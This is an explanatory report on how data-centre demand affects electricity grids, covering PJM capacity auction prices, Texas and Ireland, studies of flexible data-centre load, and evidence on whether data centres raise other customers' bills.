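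A higher price could not have helped much by 2028 in any case. PJM normally holds these auctions at least three years ahead, but after a series of delays it held this one about 23 months ahead, which is less time than it takes to get a turbine. Investors also have other reasons to wait. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) cites uncertain growth in data centres and the prospect that PJM will change the market's rules.

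New plants and upgrades contributed 2,668 MW in the 2026/27 auction, 774 MW in the next and 525 MW in the latest. In the latest auction, PJM bought 3,733 MW more accredited capacity than in the previous one, but most of the increase came from a more generous rating of existing plants, coal units converting to gas, and plants that had not taken part in the previous auction.

The same transmission bottleneck can trap surplus power in an area in one season and keep out needed power in another. Without the cap, northern Illinois would have had the highest price in the region, at $776.69. But last winter its energy prices sometimes fell below zero because surplus power could not leave the area, a consumer advocate told Utility Dive.

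A shortfall against the target means that PJM expects to run with slimmer reserves and more risk, not that the lights will go out. All its customers share that risk, whether or not they live near a data centre. Operation has been tight only briefly so far. In July 2026, PJM (2026) counted 41 five-minute intervals (under three and a half hours in total) of shortage pricing, which automatically raises the energy price when reserves are low.

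### The market monitor's $29.4 billion

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse and bad design, estimates that data centres account for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges from these four auctions. The estimate is the difference between the actual charges and what they would have been if the demand forecast had left out data centres.

The load figures come from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The first year's charge is the $9.33 billion cited by S&P Global (2026), and the second year's is the $29.4 billion total minus the charges for the other three years.

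| Delivery year | Data-centre load in the forecast (MW) | Of which growth beyond existing load (MW) | Charges attributed to data centres | Share of all charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 | 4,654 | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 | 7,892 | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 | 13,018 | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 | 16,436 | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The load nearly triples while the charge falls, mostly because more demand cannot raise the price once it has reached the cap. Without a cap, the data-centre effect in the latest auction would have been roughly $19.6 billion out of $29.7 billion, or two thirds.

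Under this method, a modest load can produce a large sum. In a small hypothetical market, for example, owners offer 95,000 MW at $60 or less and another 5,000 MW at $180, with a price cap of $325.

| | Without data centres | With data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed (MW) | 94,000 | 102,000 |
| Capacity bought (MW) | 94,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per MW-day | $60 | $325 |
| Charges for the year | $2.1 billion | $11.9 billion |

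The monitor's method would attribute $9.8 billion to the data centres. They would pay only about $0.9 billion of the charges, since they account for 8% of the peak, and other customers would pay the rest to the owners of plants that mostly existed already. The same transfer happens in the energy market when a data centre raises the price of every MWh, but it is bigger in the capacity market because the supply curve is steeper there.

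Taking 8,000 MW of factories or air conditioning out of the hypothetical market would save the same $9.8 billion, so the method does not show that data centres are uniquely to blame. In a tight market, the method attributes the whole jump in price to each large block of demand, and the separate shares add up to far more than 100%. Data centres are still a reasonable block to single out because their demand is what changed. Calpine Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025) attributes 5,100 of the 5,250 MW of growth in that year's forecast peak to them.

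The estimate also assumes that owners would have made the same offers if no data centres had been expected. Some old plants might have closed in that case, which would have raised the price without data centres and made the data centres' effect smaller.

Other factors also tightened the market. By the monitor's figures, the 2025/26 auction would have cost about $5.4 billion with no data centres at all, against $2.2 billion the year before. Part of the increase arose because Dominion's area rejoined the auction that year and PJM adopted a stricter way of rating plants. RTO Insider quotes the monitor as saying supply would have become tight eventually, but slowly enough for the market to react.

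### Is the scarcity real?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips, data centres and power, puts most of the blame on PJM. Its analysts spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* that errors in that model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The firm has customers with a stake in data-centre growth, and outsiders cannot easily check the figure because the firm shares its method only with subscribers.

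The kind of effect claimed is still plausible, because PJM's capacity figures depend heavily on its model. The capacity requirement rose by 3,613 MW between the last two auctions, but only about 1,300 MW of that came from higher forecast demand. The other 2,300 MW or so came from an increase, from 0.926 to 0.9401, in the factor that converts peak demand into accredited capacity. The same revision raised the ratings of existing plants, which cancelled out much of this increase. But it added thousands of megawatts to both supply and the requirement without any new plants or connections.

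The monitor's and SemiAnalysis's calculations could both be right. If PJM had overstated the requirement by 7,000 MW in the hypothetical market, correcting the mistake would bring the price back to $60 and save $9.8 billion, just as removing the data centres would. Subtracting one saving from the other would not show who is at fault.

In the opinion article *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, Atlantic Council experts Greene and Willey (2026) argue that PJM relies too much on short-term prices. They say longer contracts would give developers more certainty and expose customers to fewer sudden price jumps. They may well be right, but a contract signed today would not deliver a gas plant by 2028 either.

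The forecast itself is the more serious worry. According to the monitor's figures in Utility Dive, $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion attributed to data centres in the first three auctions was for expected growth beyond the data centres already running. In the latest auction, that growth was 16,436 MW, or about 15,500 MW of accredited capacity. Without it, the plants that cleared would have exceeded the target by about 8,600 MW. If a little under half of the expected growth fails to appear by 2028, there is no shortfall.

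There are signs that much of the forecast demand will not appear. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to fill the capacity gap. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). That would be a cut of about nine tenths, within months of an auction that cleared at the price cap.

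A grid operator has to buy capacity before it knows which data centres will open. If PJM ignored the forecasts and the data centres came anyway, everyone on the grid would face a shortage. But existing customers pay for the extra capacity whether or not the forecast proves right. If the data centres don't arrive, customers will have paid scarcity prices in a year with adequate reserves.

The monitor wants to take data centres out of the main auction. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres would sign contracts for their own generation, and that those that couldn't would buy capacity through a separate auction under 15-year contracts. This would protect other customers from paying for phantom load. In the first years, it would mainly determine who pays for a shortage and who bears the risk, because it would not create more turbines or faster connections.

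### What PJM is doing about it

In January 2026, PJM's board chose two remedies, including "connect and manage", the curtailment plan that FERC mostly rejected in October. The plan would have let data centres without new generation connect sooner, but in a shortage their power would have been cut instead of other customers'. The rejection left all customers sharing the risk of losing power.

The other remedy is the reliability backstop, a one-time auction that would pay for new capacity. PJM filed the plan on 31 July and meant to take offers from 30 September to 21 October. FERC approved it only in part, because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). PJM filed an amended version on 29 October. Bidding would open on 1 March 2027, and winners would be named on 10 May (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *PJM Fixes Data Center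 Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart*).

The backstop could bring supply that would not otherwise be built, since it pays for capacity that the ordinary auction did not attract. However, PJM has floated a price limit of $555 per megawatt-day, which the BNP Paribas analyst thought was probably not enough on its own to get a large gas plant built. Since June, PJM has also been introducing large customers to generators so that they can sign long-term contracts directly (PJM, 2026).

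In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its next ordinary capacity auction until data centres are out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). On 27 November the consumer advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois took the request to FERC. PJM and its board want to go ahead, citing the price cap and the disruption that a delay would cause (Focal News, 2026, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*).

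FERC had not ruled by 7 December, two days before bidding was to open. Bidding for 2029/30 runs from 9 to 15 December, with a price cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91 (Liu 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*), so there is no result yet. If PJM buys about as much capacity as last time, the difference between the cap and the floor would total nearly $8 billion, roughly the most that a different forecast could save customers.

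### Did anyone in PJM use less?

So far, other users in PJM have mostly paid more, and few have gone without electricity. Total use in the region rose by 2.5% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. In the latest auction, the amount of demand that customers offered to cut in return for payment fell from 7,641 to 7,365 MW, even though the price was about eleven times that of 2024/25.

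Higher prices will still have discouraged some electricity use. Utility Dive (2026) reports that the monitor attributes $10.48 per MWh of this year's wholesale cost to data centres' effect on capacity charges alone. If customers pay an average of $160 per MWh in total and the full $10.48 is passed on to them, that is a 6.6% increase. With the short-run demand elasticity of 0.1 used earlier, they would cut their use by 0.7%, or about 5 TWh of the 820 TWh that PJM delivers in a year.

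Much of that saving does not free electricity for other users. Customers are responding to charges based largely on data centres that did not exist when PJM drew up the forecast. Where those sites have not opened, households are using less electricity so that the grid can reserve capacity for demand that may not come.

### Texas, which has no capacity auction

Most of Texas has its own grid and market, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). ERCOT pays generators for energy and some short-term reserves, but does not hold capacity auctions years in advance. When supply is short, the hourly price can rise to $5,000 per MWh. Twenty hours a year at that price add about $11 per MWh to the average price for a customer with constant use. Generators earn most of their extra profit in those few hours, and the prospect of that profit is supposed to attract new plants.

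A data centre that exists only in a forecast therefore costs other Texas customers nothing in the energy market until it switches on, though they may still pay for power lines that a utility builds to serve it. The system's weakness is that nobody has a duty to hold a set reserve, so if investors build too little, there may not be enough electricity to meet demand. In February 2021, when a winter storm froze power stations and gas supplies, ERCOT ordered blackouts that reached more than four million homes and businesses. Data centres had little to do with that shortage, but ERCOT would have to cut customers off in any shortage that higher prices could not resolve.

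Supply has responded faster in Texas than in PJM. ERCOT lets a new generator connect before all the necessary line upgrades are finished, as long as it accepts cuts to its output when lines are full. That suits solar farms and batteries, which also don't need turbines.

The load is also growing very fast. A November 2026 study of Texas covers 371 projects totalling 38.9 GW, about 45% of the 85.5 GW peak that ERCOT recorded in August 2023. If half of that load ran at the peak, the state would need far more evening supply than it has, because solar output falls before demand does.

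How much of such a load the grid can serve depends on where the load is. Suppose western plants can generate 12,000 MW, local users take 5,000, and a line carries its maximum of 4,000 to the east, leaving 3,000 idle. Eastern plants generate 20,000 MW, which with the imports meets eastern demand of 24,000. A new 1,000 MW data centre in the west can run on the idle plants. In the east, the same data centre would leave 1,000 MW of demand unserved, even though the state as a whole has enough capacity.

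A 1,000 MW line from west to east would end the eastern shortage without any new power station. If the shortage would otherwise last 50 hours a year, and going without power costs users $20,000 per MWh, the line would save them $1 billion a year. It would also let cheap western plants replace expensive eastern ones the rest of the time. But a line can take as long to build as a gas plant, and a data centre can open much sooner than either.

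In a simulation by Crosier and colleagues that held Texas supply fixed, the wholesale price doubled within ten years and traditional users consumed less. This is a limiting case and a poor forecast, because developers have been adding a lot of solar and storage. Up to 2025, data centres raised Texas wholesale prices, but there is little sign that other users went short of electricity.

### Ireland, where the grid said no

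Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Most of them are around Dublin, where the power lines and nearby power stations could not meet the growing demand. Ireland's share is more than four times that of the United States, so Ireland reached the limits of its system earlier.

In November 2021 Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities told the grid companies to judge each new data centre mainly by whether its area was already constrained, whether it could bring generation or storage to match its demand, and whether it could cut its use when asked. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, then indicated that it was unlikely to offer new connections around Dublin until about 2028. Sites that already had contracts could still expand into the capacity they had reserved, so consumption kept rising for years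 after the restrictions began.

The regulator replaced this with a fuller policy in December 2025. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity it requests, and that plant must take part in the wholesale market. New renewable generation in Ireland must also match at least 80% of the data centre's annual electricity use, though the data centre has several years to reach that level.

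The two conditions address capacity and energy separately. The plant on or near the site, which in practice will often burn gas, keeps the data centre from using up other customers' reserve at the peak. The renewable condition covers the rest of the year and, unlike PJM's capacity rules, requires new supply. It does not require renewable output to match consumption hour by hour, so a data centre can comply and still run on gas on a windless winter evening.

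In Ireland, the shortage mainly affected data centres that were refused grid connections. Households and other businesses kept their supply, though the state had to arrange temporary emergency generators when reserves ran low in the early 2020s. Some of the refused projects will have gone to other countries, where they add to electricity demand.

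## Can flexible data centres run on spare capacity?

Grids run short of generating capacity for only a few hours a year. Power companies build enough plants to meet the highest demand they expect, plus a reserve, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. A data centre that used less power during those few hours could run on existing plants for the rest of the year without taking electricity from other customers. Engineers call such a data centre a flexible load, one whose owner can cut, delay or move its demand elsewhere when the grid is strained.

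The usual measure of idle capacity is the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) reports load factors from 43 to 61%, with an average of 53%, for 22 areas that cover 95% of US peak demand. With a load factor of 53%, a grid with a peak of 100,000 MW supplies about 53,000 MW in an average hour.

### The Duke estimate

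Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much constant new load each area could take if that load were reduced when necessary. They set the ceiling at the highest demand the area had met between 2016 and 2024, with separate figures for summer and winter. They then added the same new load to every hour of those nine years and counted any demand above the ceiling as electricity the new load would have to do without.

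For example, if the ceiling is 100,000 MW and other users want 93,000 MW, a new load of 10,000 MW must cut its use by 3,000 MW in that hour. Norris and colleagues adjusted the size of the new load until the electricity it gave up averaged a chosen share of the most it could use in a year. The last column below applies their results to a 100 MW data centre.

| Share of annual use given up | New load that fits (GW) | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut (hours) | Average cut by a 100 MW data centre (MW) |
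|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 | 26 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 | 25 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 | 24 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 | 24 |

The 98 GW is nearly four times the average draw of all US data centres in 2025. PJM could take 18 GW of it, slightly more than the data-centre load growth PJM has forecast for 2028/29. Texas could take 10 GW.

A 100 MW data centre that gives up 0.5% of its annual 876,000 MWh loses 4,380 MWh, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 44 hours. It would instead spread the loss over 177 hours, cutting its use by about a quarter on average during that time. It would keep at least half its power in 155 of those hours and lose more than half in the other 22.

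On the hypothetical grid with 1,150 MW of plants, a 100 MW data centre took 30 MW from other users for 60 hours on hot evenings. If it cuts its own use by 30 MW in those hours, it uses 1,800 MWh less (0.2% of its annual use) and nobody else loses power. But the oil plants still run, and the wholesale price is still $356 per MWh. To keep the price at $47, the data centre would have to cut its use by 80 MW, which would reduce its annual use by 0.55%.

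The Duke ceiling works like the 30 MW cut. The new load may raise total demand to the old peak in every hour, so the most expensive plants run for far more hours than before. Other users keep their supply but pay more for it, and a few will use less as a result.

### What the estimate leaves out

Norris and colleagues call their figure a first-order estimate and warn against reading it as the amount of load the grid can connect. The estimate leaves out power lines, so a data centre could stay below the regional ceiling and still overload the lines near its site.

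The Google-funded paper *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) examined whether flexible data centres could run on spare grid capacity at six possible sites in one PJM utility's area. Transmission lines limited the supply at four of them. Even so, grid power was available in more than 99% of hours, and the sites needed their own batteries, generators or cuts in computing for only 40 to 70 hours a year. Line problems lasted 4 to 16 hours at a time, much longer than the two-hour average in the Duke study.

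The same work gives a much smaller figure for the generating capacity that flexibility saves. In its model, each 1,000 MW of ordinary data-centre load leads to 2,170 MW of new gas, battery, solar and wind capacity. Making a fifth of the load flexible cuts that by 273 MW, or about an eighth. The sites could open three to five years sooner, but only if they also paid for new capacity to cover the rest of their load. The Duke method assumes that the plants that met past peaks are still available, whereas Brancucci and colleagues assumed that PJM had no surplus.

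Norris and colleagues also don't account for maintenance. They applied the summer ceiling to April, May, September and October, when owners take plants out of service for repairs. Kay and colleagues found that data centres raised generation costs most in spring and autumn because of this maintenance. A grid that runs at its old peak for 177 hours a year, instead of a handful, is also more likely to have a large plant break down during those hours. Norris and colleagues leave out the reserve that every area keeps above its expected peak, which makes their estimate of spare capacity too low, but using up that reserve would leave less protection against breakdowns.

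Flexible data centres can cause a great deal of pollution even if they displace no other users. A constant 98 GW load, less 0.5% for curtailment, would use about 850 TWh a year, roughly a fifth of current US electricity use. Canary Media quotes John Wilson of the consultancy Grid Strategies as saying that the power needed over a whole year may be as important as the peak. If gas plants supplied all 850 TWh, they would burn between a sixth and a fifth of US gas production. At 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, a typical short-run marginal emissions rate, 850 TWh would add more than 400 million tonnes a year.

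### Moving work to cheaper hours

Data centres can also delay or bring forward work throughout the year, which affects which power plants run and eventually which ones are built or closed. In *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used GenX, a capacity expansion model, to study this for 2030 in Texas, the Mid-Atlantic states and the western US grid. They assumed that data centres run at about 80% of capacity, which leaves room to catch up on delayed work. They varied how much work could be shifted and by how long, from 1 to 24 hours.

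| Region | Wind and solar share of generation | Largest cut in system cost | Effect of flexibility on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 54% | 5% | Up to 40% lower |
| Western grid | 33% | 2% | Up to 3% higher |
| Mid-Atlantic | 22% | 4% | Up to 3% higher |

Costs fell in every region and at every level of flexibility. The share of the load that could shift mattered more than how long it could be delayed. In Texas, when only a tenth of the load could shift, costs fell by less than 2% however long the delay.

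Moving work to a cheaper hour can raise or lower emissions, depending on which plants supply the extra power. Suppose a data centre moves 100 MWh of work out of an evening when gas plants are marginal, at $47 and 0.4 tonnes per MWh. If the work moves to a windy night when turbines would otherwise stand idle, emissions fall by 40 tonnes. If it moves to a still night when coal plants have spare output, at $31 and 0.9 tonnes per MWh, the system saves $1,600 but emissions rise by 50 tonnes.

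Investment strengthens both effects. Shifting work into windy and sunny hours makes new wind and solar farms more profitable, and in Texas the model built enough wind to close much of the coal fleet. Shifting also flattens the demand left over after wind and solar, which suits coal plants because they run best at steady output. In the Mid-Atlantic, the model closed some extra coal plants, but the rest ran so much harder that average coal utilisation rose from 50% to 59% (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026, *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions*, the journal version of the study).

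Knittel and colleagues tested this explanation by making wind and solar 1.3 times as expensive in Texas. The renewable share fell to 21%, coal plants stayed open, and flexibility raised emissions by up to 5%. Congress has since cut short the tax credits for new wind and solar farms. Losing a 30% credit raises a developer's net construction cost by 43%, so if the main Texas case includes the credits, the 40% figure is probably too optimistic. Elsewhere, flexibility adds much less to emissions than data-centre growth itself does. In the Mid-Atlantic model, data-centre growth adds 47 million tonnes a year, and flexibility adds at most about 8 million more.

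The model's assumptions also favour flexibility. A single planner with perfect foresight makes all the decisions, moving work costs nothing, and developers can build as much as they like by 2030.

### How much new capacity flexibility avoids

Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing (2026) of Duke's Nicholas Institute looked at the next decade with a model that includes the cost of building plants. Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* gives the results for new gas plants:

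- If data centres leave the grid in the costliest 1 or 2% of peak hours, utilities build up to 15% less new gas capacity, a saving of about 12 GW.
- If 20% of data-centre demand can move at any time of year, they build nearly 20% less.
- If 50% can move, they build slightly more than half as much.

The first result implies about 80 GW of new gas plants without flexibility. Most of them would therefore be built even if every data centre cut its demand at the peak, because a load that runs all year needs energy as well as capacity. Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) estimates total savings of $40 billion to $150 billion over the decade in most scenarios, and finds that moving computing work between regions avoids more gas plants than moving it between hours.

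Ross and Ewing found that flexibility may raise emissions at first, when it changes how existing coal and gas plants run, but generally lowers them later because utilities build fewer gas plants. The MIT model also allows new plants to be built, yet flexibility still raises Mid-Atlantic emissions in 2030. The mechanism is the same in both models, which differ mainly in how long old coal plants last. The Duke model leaves out customers' demands for uninterrupted service and the problem of enforcing cuts in power use, and the Nicholas Institute advises treating the model's specific findings as illustrations of broad trends.

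### When data centres chase the same low prices

Each company schedules its own work to reduce its own bill. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou, 2026) models 11 Texas sites owned by six companies, using records of real computing jobs and expected 2030 capacities. Shifting work to cheaper hours cut the companies' electricity bills by 7 to 21% in a summer week and 11 to 29% in a winter week. It also raised the sites' combined summer peak from 7.2 to 9.2 GW, because the companies all moved work into the same hours. The largest hourly change at any one site rose from 0.19 to 1.6 GW.

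The effect on power lines was less predictable. Pan and colleagues counted congested line-hours, adding up the hours in which each line was congested, for the summer week:

| What the companies could change | Electricity bill | Congested line-hours |
|---|---|---|
| When work runs | −10.4% | −33.5% |
| Where work runs | −13.3% | −15.5% |
| Both | −17.6% | +0.1% |

Congestion on power lines fell when companies could shift their data centres' electricity use either between sites or between hours. When they could do both, they could crowd into the cheapest sites at the cheapest hours, and the new congestion cancelled out the improvement. No company pays for the congestion it causes on somebody else's line.

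Moving data-centre work into cheap hours also raised prices in those hours. In a second model, which covers the whole continental grid, prices at one Texas location rose from near zero to about $10 per MWh in some hours. Batteries earn money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, and their weekly earnings there fell by a third. On a rough calculation, a battery would take 17 years to pay for itself instead of 12, which is longer than its assumed life of 15 years. Flexible data centres could therefore discourage investment in batteries, leaving less capacity for other users at the evening peak.

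These figures are an upper bound. Pan and colleagues modelled only one week per season, let companies move and interrupt jobs at no cost, and used records from a cheap class of computing that customers expect to be interrupted. Most AI work is probably harder to move.

### How much AI work can wait

Model training can pause and resume from a saved copy, but a person waiting for a chatbot's answer will notice a delay. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on 256 AI chips at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. Emerald AI's software slowed chips down, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. It cut power use by 25% for three hours on two days of high demand, without batteries or generators.

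The software sorted jobs into tiers, from those it could not slow at all to those it could slow by half. The jobs it could not slow took up between 0% and 44% of the machines, depending on the mix. At 44%, the other machines would have to cut their power by about 45% to cut the total by 25%. The team chose the jobs and their tiers with industry partners, so the trial shows that the control system works but gives little evidence of how many paying customers would accept a slowdown.

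A trial in London tested faster and longer power cuts. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026, *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*) ran a 130 kW cluster for five days while EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent it requests, some without warning. The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds, sustained cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours, and met all of the more than 200 power targets. But it ran training and background jobs, with no live users, and a 100 MW data centre is nearly 800 times larger. Emerald AI, which sells the software, led both trials.

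Data centres can sometimes send live requests to another region. During a winter peak in Virginia, Williams and colleagues sent 10% of one cluster's live traffic to Illinois. Northern Illinois is also part of PJM, so a move like this can relieve Virginia's lines without reducing PJM's total demand. Moving work to another grid would also reduce PJM's demand. In a paper summarised by the University of Chicago, Chris Dunlap found that in 198 of 200 hours of stress in northern Illinois, at least one other US grid region was operating normally. The companies would still need idle servers in that region, and several gigawatts of new load may strain a grid that had been operating normally.

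The 25% cut achieved in Phoenix happens to match the average cut in the Duke estimate, but a cut that size is harder to achieve across all data centres. EPRI attributes about 30% of a model's annual electricity to training and 60% to answering requests. Since AI accounts for 15 to 25% of data-centre electricity, training, which can be postponed, is about 5 to 8% of the total. Some conventional work can also wait, and chips can run more slowly without stopping. New campuses built for training could cut much more than the average. Hardly any site could cut its computing by more than half in the 22 worst hours without interrupting users.

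### Batteries, generators and other people's cuts

During those hours, a data centre would probably switch to its own power supply. Norris and colleagues count on-site generators as flexibility, and so does the AI Energy Management Alliance, which Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched in September 2026 (Harder, 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the alliance as promoting workload shifting, energy storage and on-site generation. The grid operator sees the same drop in demand from each, but their emissions differ.

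The 100 MW data centre that has to give up 4,380 MWh of grid power a year could delay computing, use a battery or run diesel generators. If it delays computing, it uses the electricity later, and the emissions depend on the hour. If it uses a battery that loses 10% of its charge, it takes about 4,870 MWh from the grid at other times. If it runs diesel generators at 0.75 tonnes per MWh, it emits about 3,300 tonnes on site. That is less than 1% of the emissions from its annual electricity use at 0.5 tonnes per MWh, so the climate effect is small. The exhaust is a bigger problem for people living nearby, especially if dozens of sites start their generators on the same hot afternoon.

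Batteries produce no exhaust, but longer shortages require more storage. Covering a 25 MW cut for two hours takes 50 MWh, and covering it for 16 hours takes 400 MWh.

In June, Google agreed to fund a 100 MW virtual power plant (a group of other customers who are paid to shift their electricity use together) in PJM. *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM* (Lutz, 2026) reports that the company's head of data-centre energy said this is often faster and cheaper than making its own sites flexible. By October the contract had grown to more than 1 GW (Howland, 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*). This displaces other customers' electricity use, although they agree to it and are paid. It frees capacity only if Google's money produces cuts that PJM's existing programmes would not have bought anyway.

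Google's preference makes economic sense. Suppose a 100 MW AI data centre earns $1 billion a year, or about $1,140 for each MWh it uses. Its owner would lose money by stopping work to avoid an electricity price of $356 per MWh. But giving up 0.5% of the year's computing would reduce revenue by at most $5 million, while opening a year earlier would bring in $1 billion. A faster grid connection is therefore a much stronger incentive to cut power use than a high electricity price.

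That incentive disappears once the data centre is open, so the promise to cut demand has to be binding. FERC rejected most of the PJM plan that would have imposed cuts on data centres without new generation. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, reports that in June utilities and data-centre companies were still looking for common operating guidelines.

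## Do data centres raise other customers' bills?

A new data centre can raise the wholesale price of electricity and still lower other customers' bills. Wholesale power is only one of the costs that retail rates recover. The rest includes poles, power lines, repairs and staff, and in states with regulated monopolies the power stations too. Most of these costs stay about the same when a utility sells a little more. Regulators add up what the utility may recover in a year and set rates so that expected sales bring in that amount. On average:

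rate = (fixed costs + cost of power) / MWh sold

Suppose a utility sells 10 million MWh a year, pays $40 per MWh for power and has fixed costs of $800 million. A data centre then buys 1 million MWh and needs line upgrades that cost $30 million a year. The last two columns differ only in how far the wholesale price rises.

| | Before | Power rises to $42 | Power rises to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (million MWh) | 10 | 11 | 11 |
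| Fixed costs ($ million) | 800 | 830 | 830 |
| Cost of power ($ million) | 400 | 462 | 550 |
| Average rate ($/MWh) | 120.00 | 117.45 | 125.45 |

A household that uses 10 MWh a year pays $1,200 before the data centre arrives. Afterwards it pays about $1,175 if power costs $42 per MWh and about $1,255 if it costs $50. Its bill stays the same if the price rises 11%, to $44.55. Kay and colleagues estimated smaller national increases, of 3 to 5% in a spring draft and 6.9% in their October revision. The revision's estimate for Virginia is higher, at 15%, but data centres there buy far more than a tenth of the state's power, so they also spread its fixed costs further than in this example.

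The example assumes that everyone pays the same rate, but large customers usually pay less. When power costs $42 per MWh, the data centre has to pay $92 to leave other customers no worse off. That covers $42 for its own power, $30 for the upgrades, and $20 to offset the extra $2 that other customers now pay on each of their 10 million MWh. An ordinary calculation of the cost of serving the data centre would include only the first two items, which total $72. At a rate of $80, the data centre would more than cover that cost, but other customers' rates would still rise by 1%. The $20 is smaller, or absent, where the utility generates its own power or has bought it in advance.

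### The highway study

Watten and colleagues find that data centres have lowered residential rates. In their theory, lasting new demand lowers the average rate if supplying an extra MWh, including any new capacity, costs less than customers already pay per MWh on average. They put wholesale power in the Northeast at about 4 cents per kWh in 2014 to 2016. A new gas plant adds less than 4 cents, even after the recent jump in turbine prices, so the total is below the region's retail rates, which were above 10 cents. They acknowledge that the condition is harder to meet where a utility buys from a competitive market and the new load is large enough to raise the price of all the power the utility buys.

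Comparing rates in states with many and few data centres would not test the theory, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that influences where data centres go but does not otherwise affect electricity rates. Their instrument was the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which usually run beside interstates, and the 1947 plans were not based on electricity prices in 2020.

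The calculation first predicts each state's data-centre capacity from the length of its planned highways, its population, its economic output and its region. It then compares residential rates with the predicted capacity instead of the actual capacity. The data cover 48 states from 2015 to 2024 and exclude cryptocurrency mines.

Using this method, Watten and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in data-centre capacity lowers residential rates by about 0.4%. They calculate that capacity grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024 in the average residential customer's state, cutting that customer's rates by 6%. The estimated reductions in commercial and industrial rates were much smaller.

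The result depends heavily on the method:

| Comparison | Change in residential rates for 10% more capacity |
|---|---|
| Within each state over time, no instrument | −0.03% |
| Between states in the same region, no instrument | −0.01% |
| Highway instrument, 2015–2024 | −0.35% |
| Highway instrument, 2019–2024 | −0.17% |
| Highway instrument, year-to-year changes only | 0.00% |

The 6% comes from applying the whole-decade estimate to the growth since 2019. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone would give about 3%. The "160%" is a difference in logarithms, which means roughly a fivefold increase for a state that already had data centres. Watten and colleagues interpret the zero in the last row as a sign that rates take time to fall, but the result would also be zero if data centres had no effect.

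The main estimate uses a weak instrument. Its F statistic, which measures how well highway length predicts data-centre capacity, is 7.8, and economists usually want at least 10. Watten and colleagues still rule out a rise in rates using a test that remains valid with a weak instrument. But that test assumes that highways affect rates only through data centres. For a given population, states with more planned highway tend to be larger and more thinly settled, which also affects the cost of delivering power. The estimated effect disappears in year-to-year changes, which such a fixed difference would not affect.

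If developers had simply picked states with cheap power, using the instrument should have made the apparent benefit smaller. Instead, it made the benefit at least ten times larger. Watten and colleagues suggest that utilities able to connect data centres quickly may also spend more on their networks, but they call this explanation speculative.

Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, whose utility sponsors gain from higher sales. Bistline works at Watershed, which sells climate-accounting software. They warn that shortages of turbines, transformers and permits could reverse the effect, as could building for data centres that never open. Their comparison between states also cannot detect anything that raises rates nationwide, such as a higher gas price.

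Some utilities report the same benefit. The Californian utility PG&E estimates that each extra gigawatt of demand could lower customers' bills by about 1%, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a review by the consultancy E3. California is a favourable case because its very high rates include large fixed costs for wildfire prevention. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and read it before publication.

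### Studies that find increases

In *Data Center Entry and U.S. Electricity Prices*, Ryu and Hiatt (2026), of the University of Southern California, tracked electricity prices at three levels. They compared places before and after a data centre opened with similar places that had none. Hiatt also co-wrote *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief for the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA) that summarises the results.

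- At individual connection points on the Californian grid, the charge for congested lines rose by $2.30 per MWh in the year after the first data centre opened. Counting later openings too, the average rise was $1.45.
- Across 55 price zones in four other markets, including PJM and Texas, the wholesale price rose by $3.44 per MWh in the year after an opening.
- At the retail level, a doubling of a utility's data-centre capacity went with a 0.62% rise in residential rates, or less than $1 a month for a typical household.

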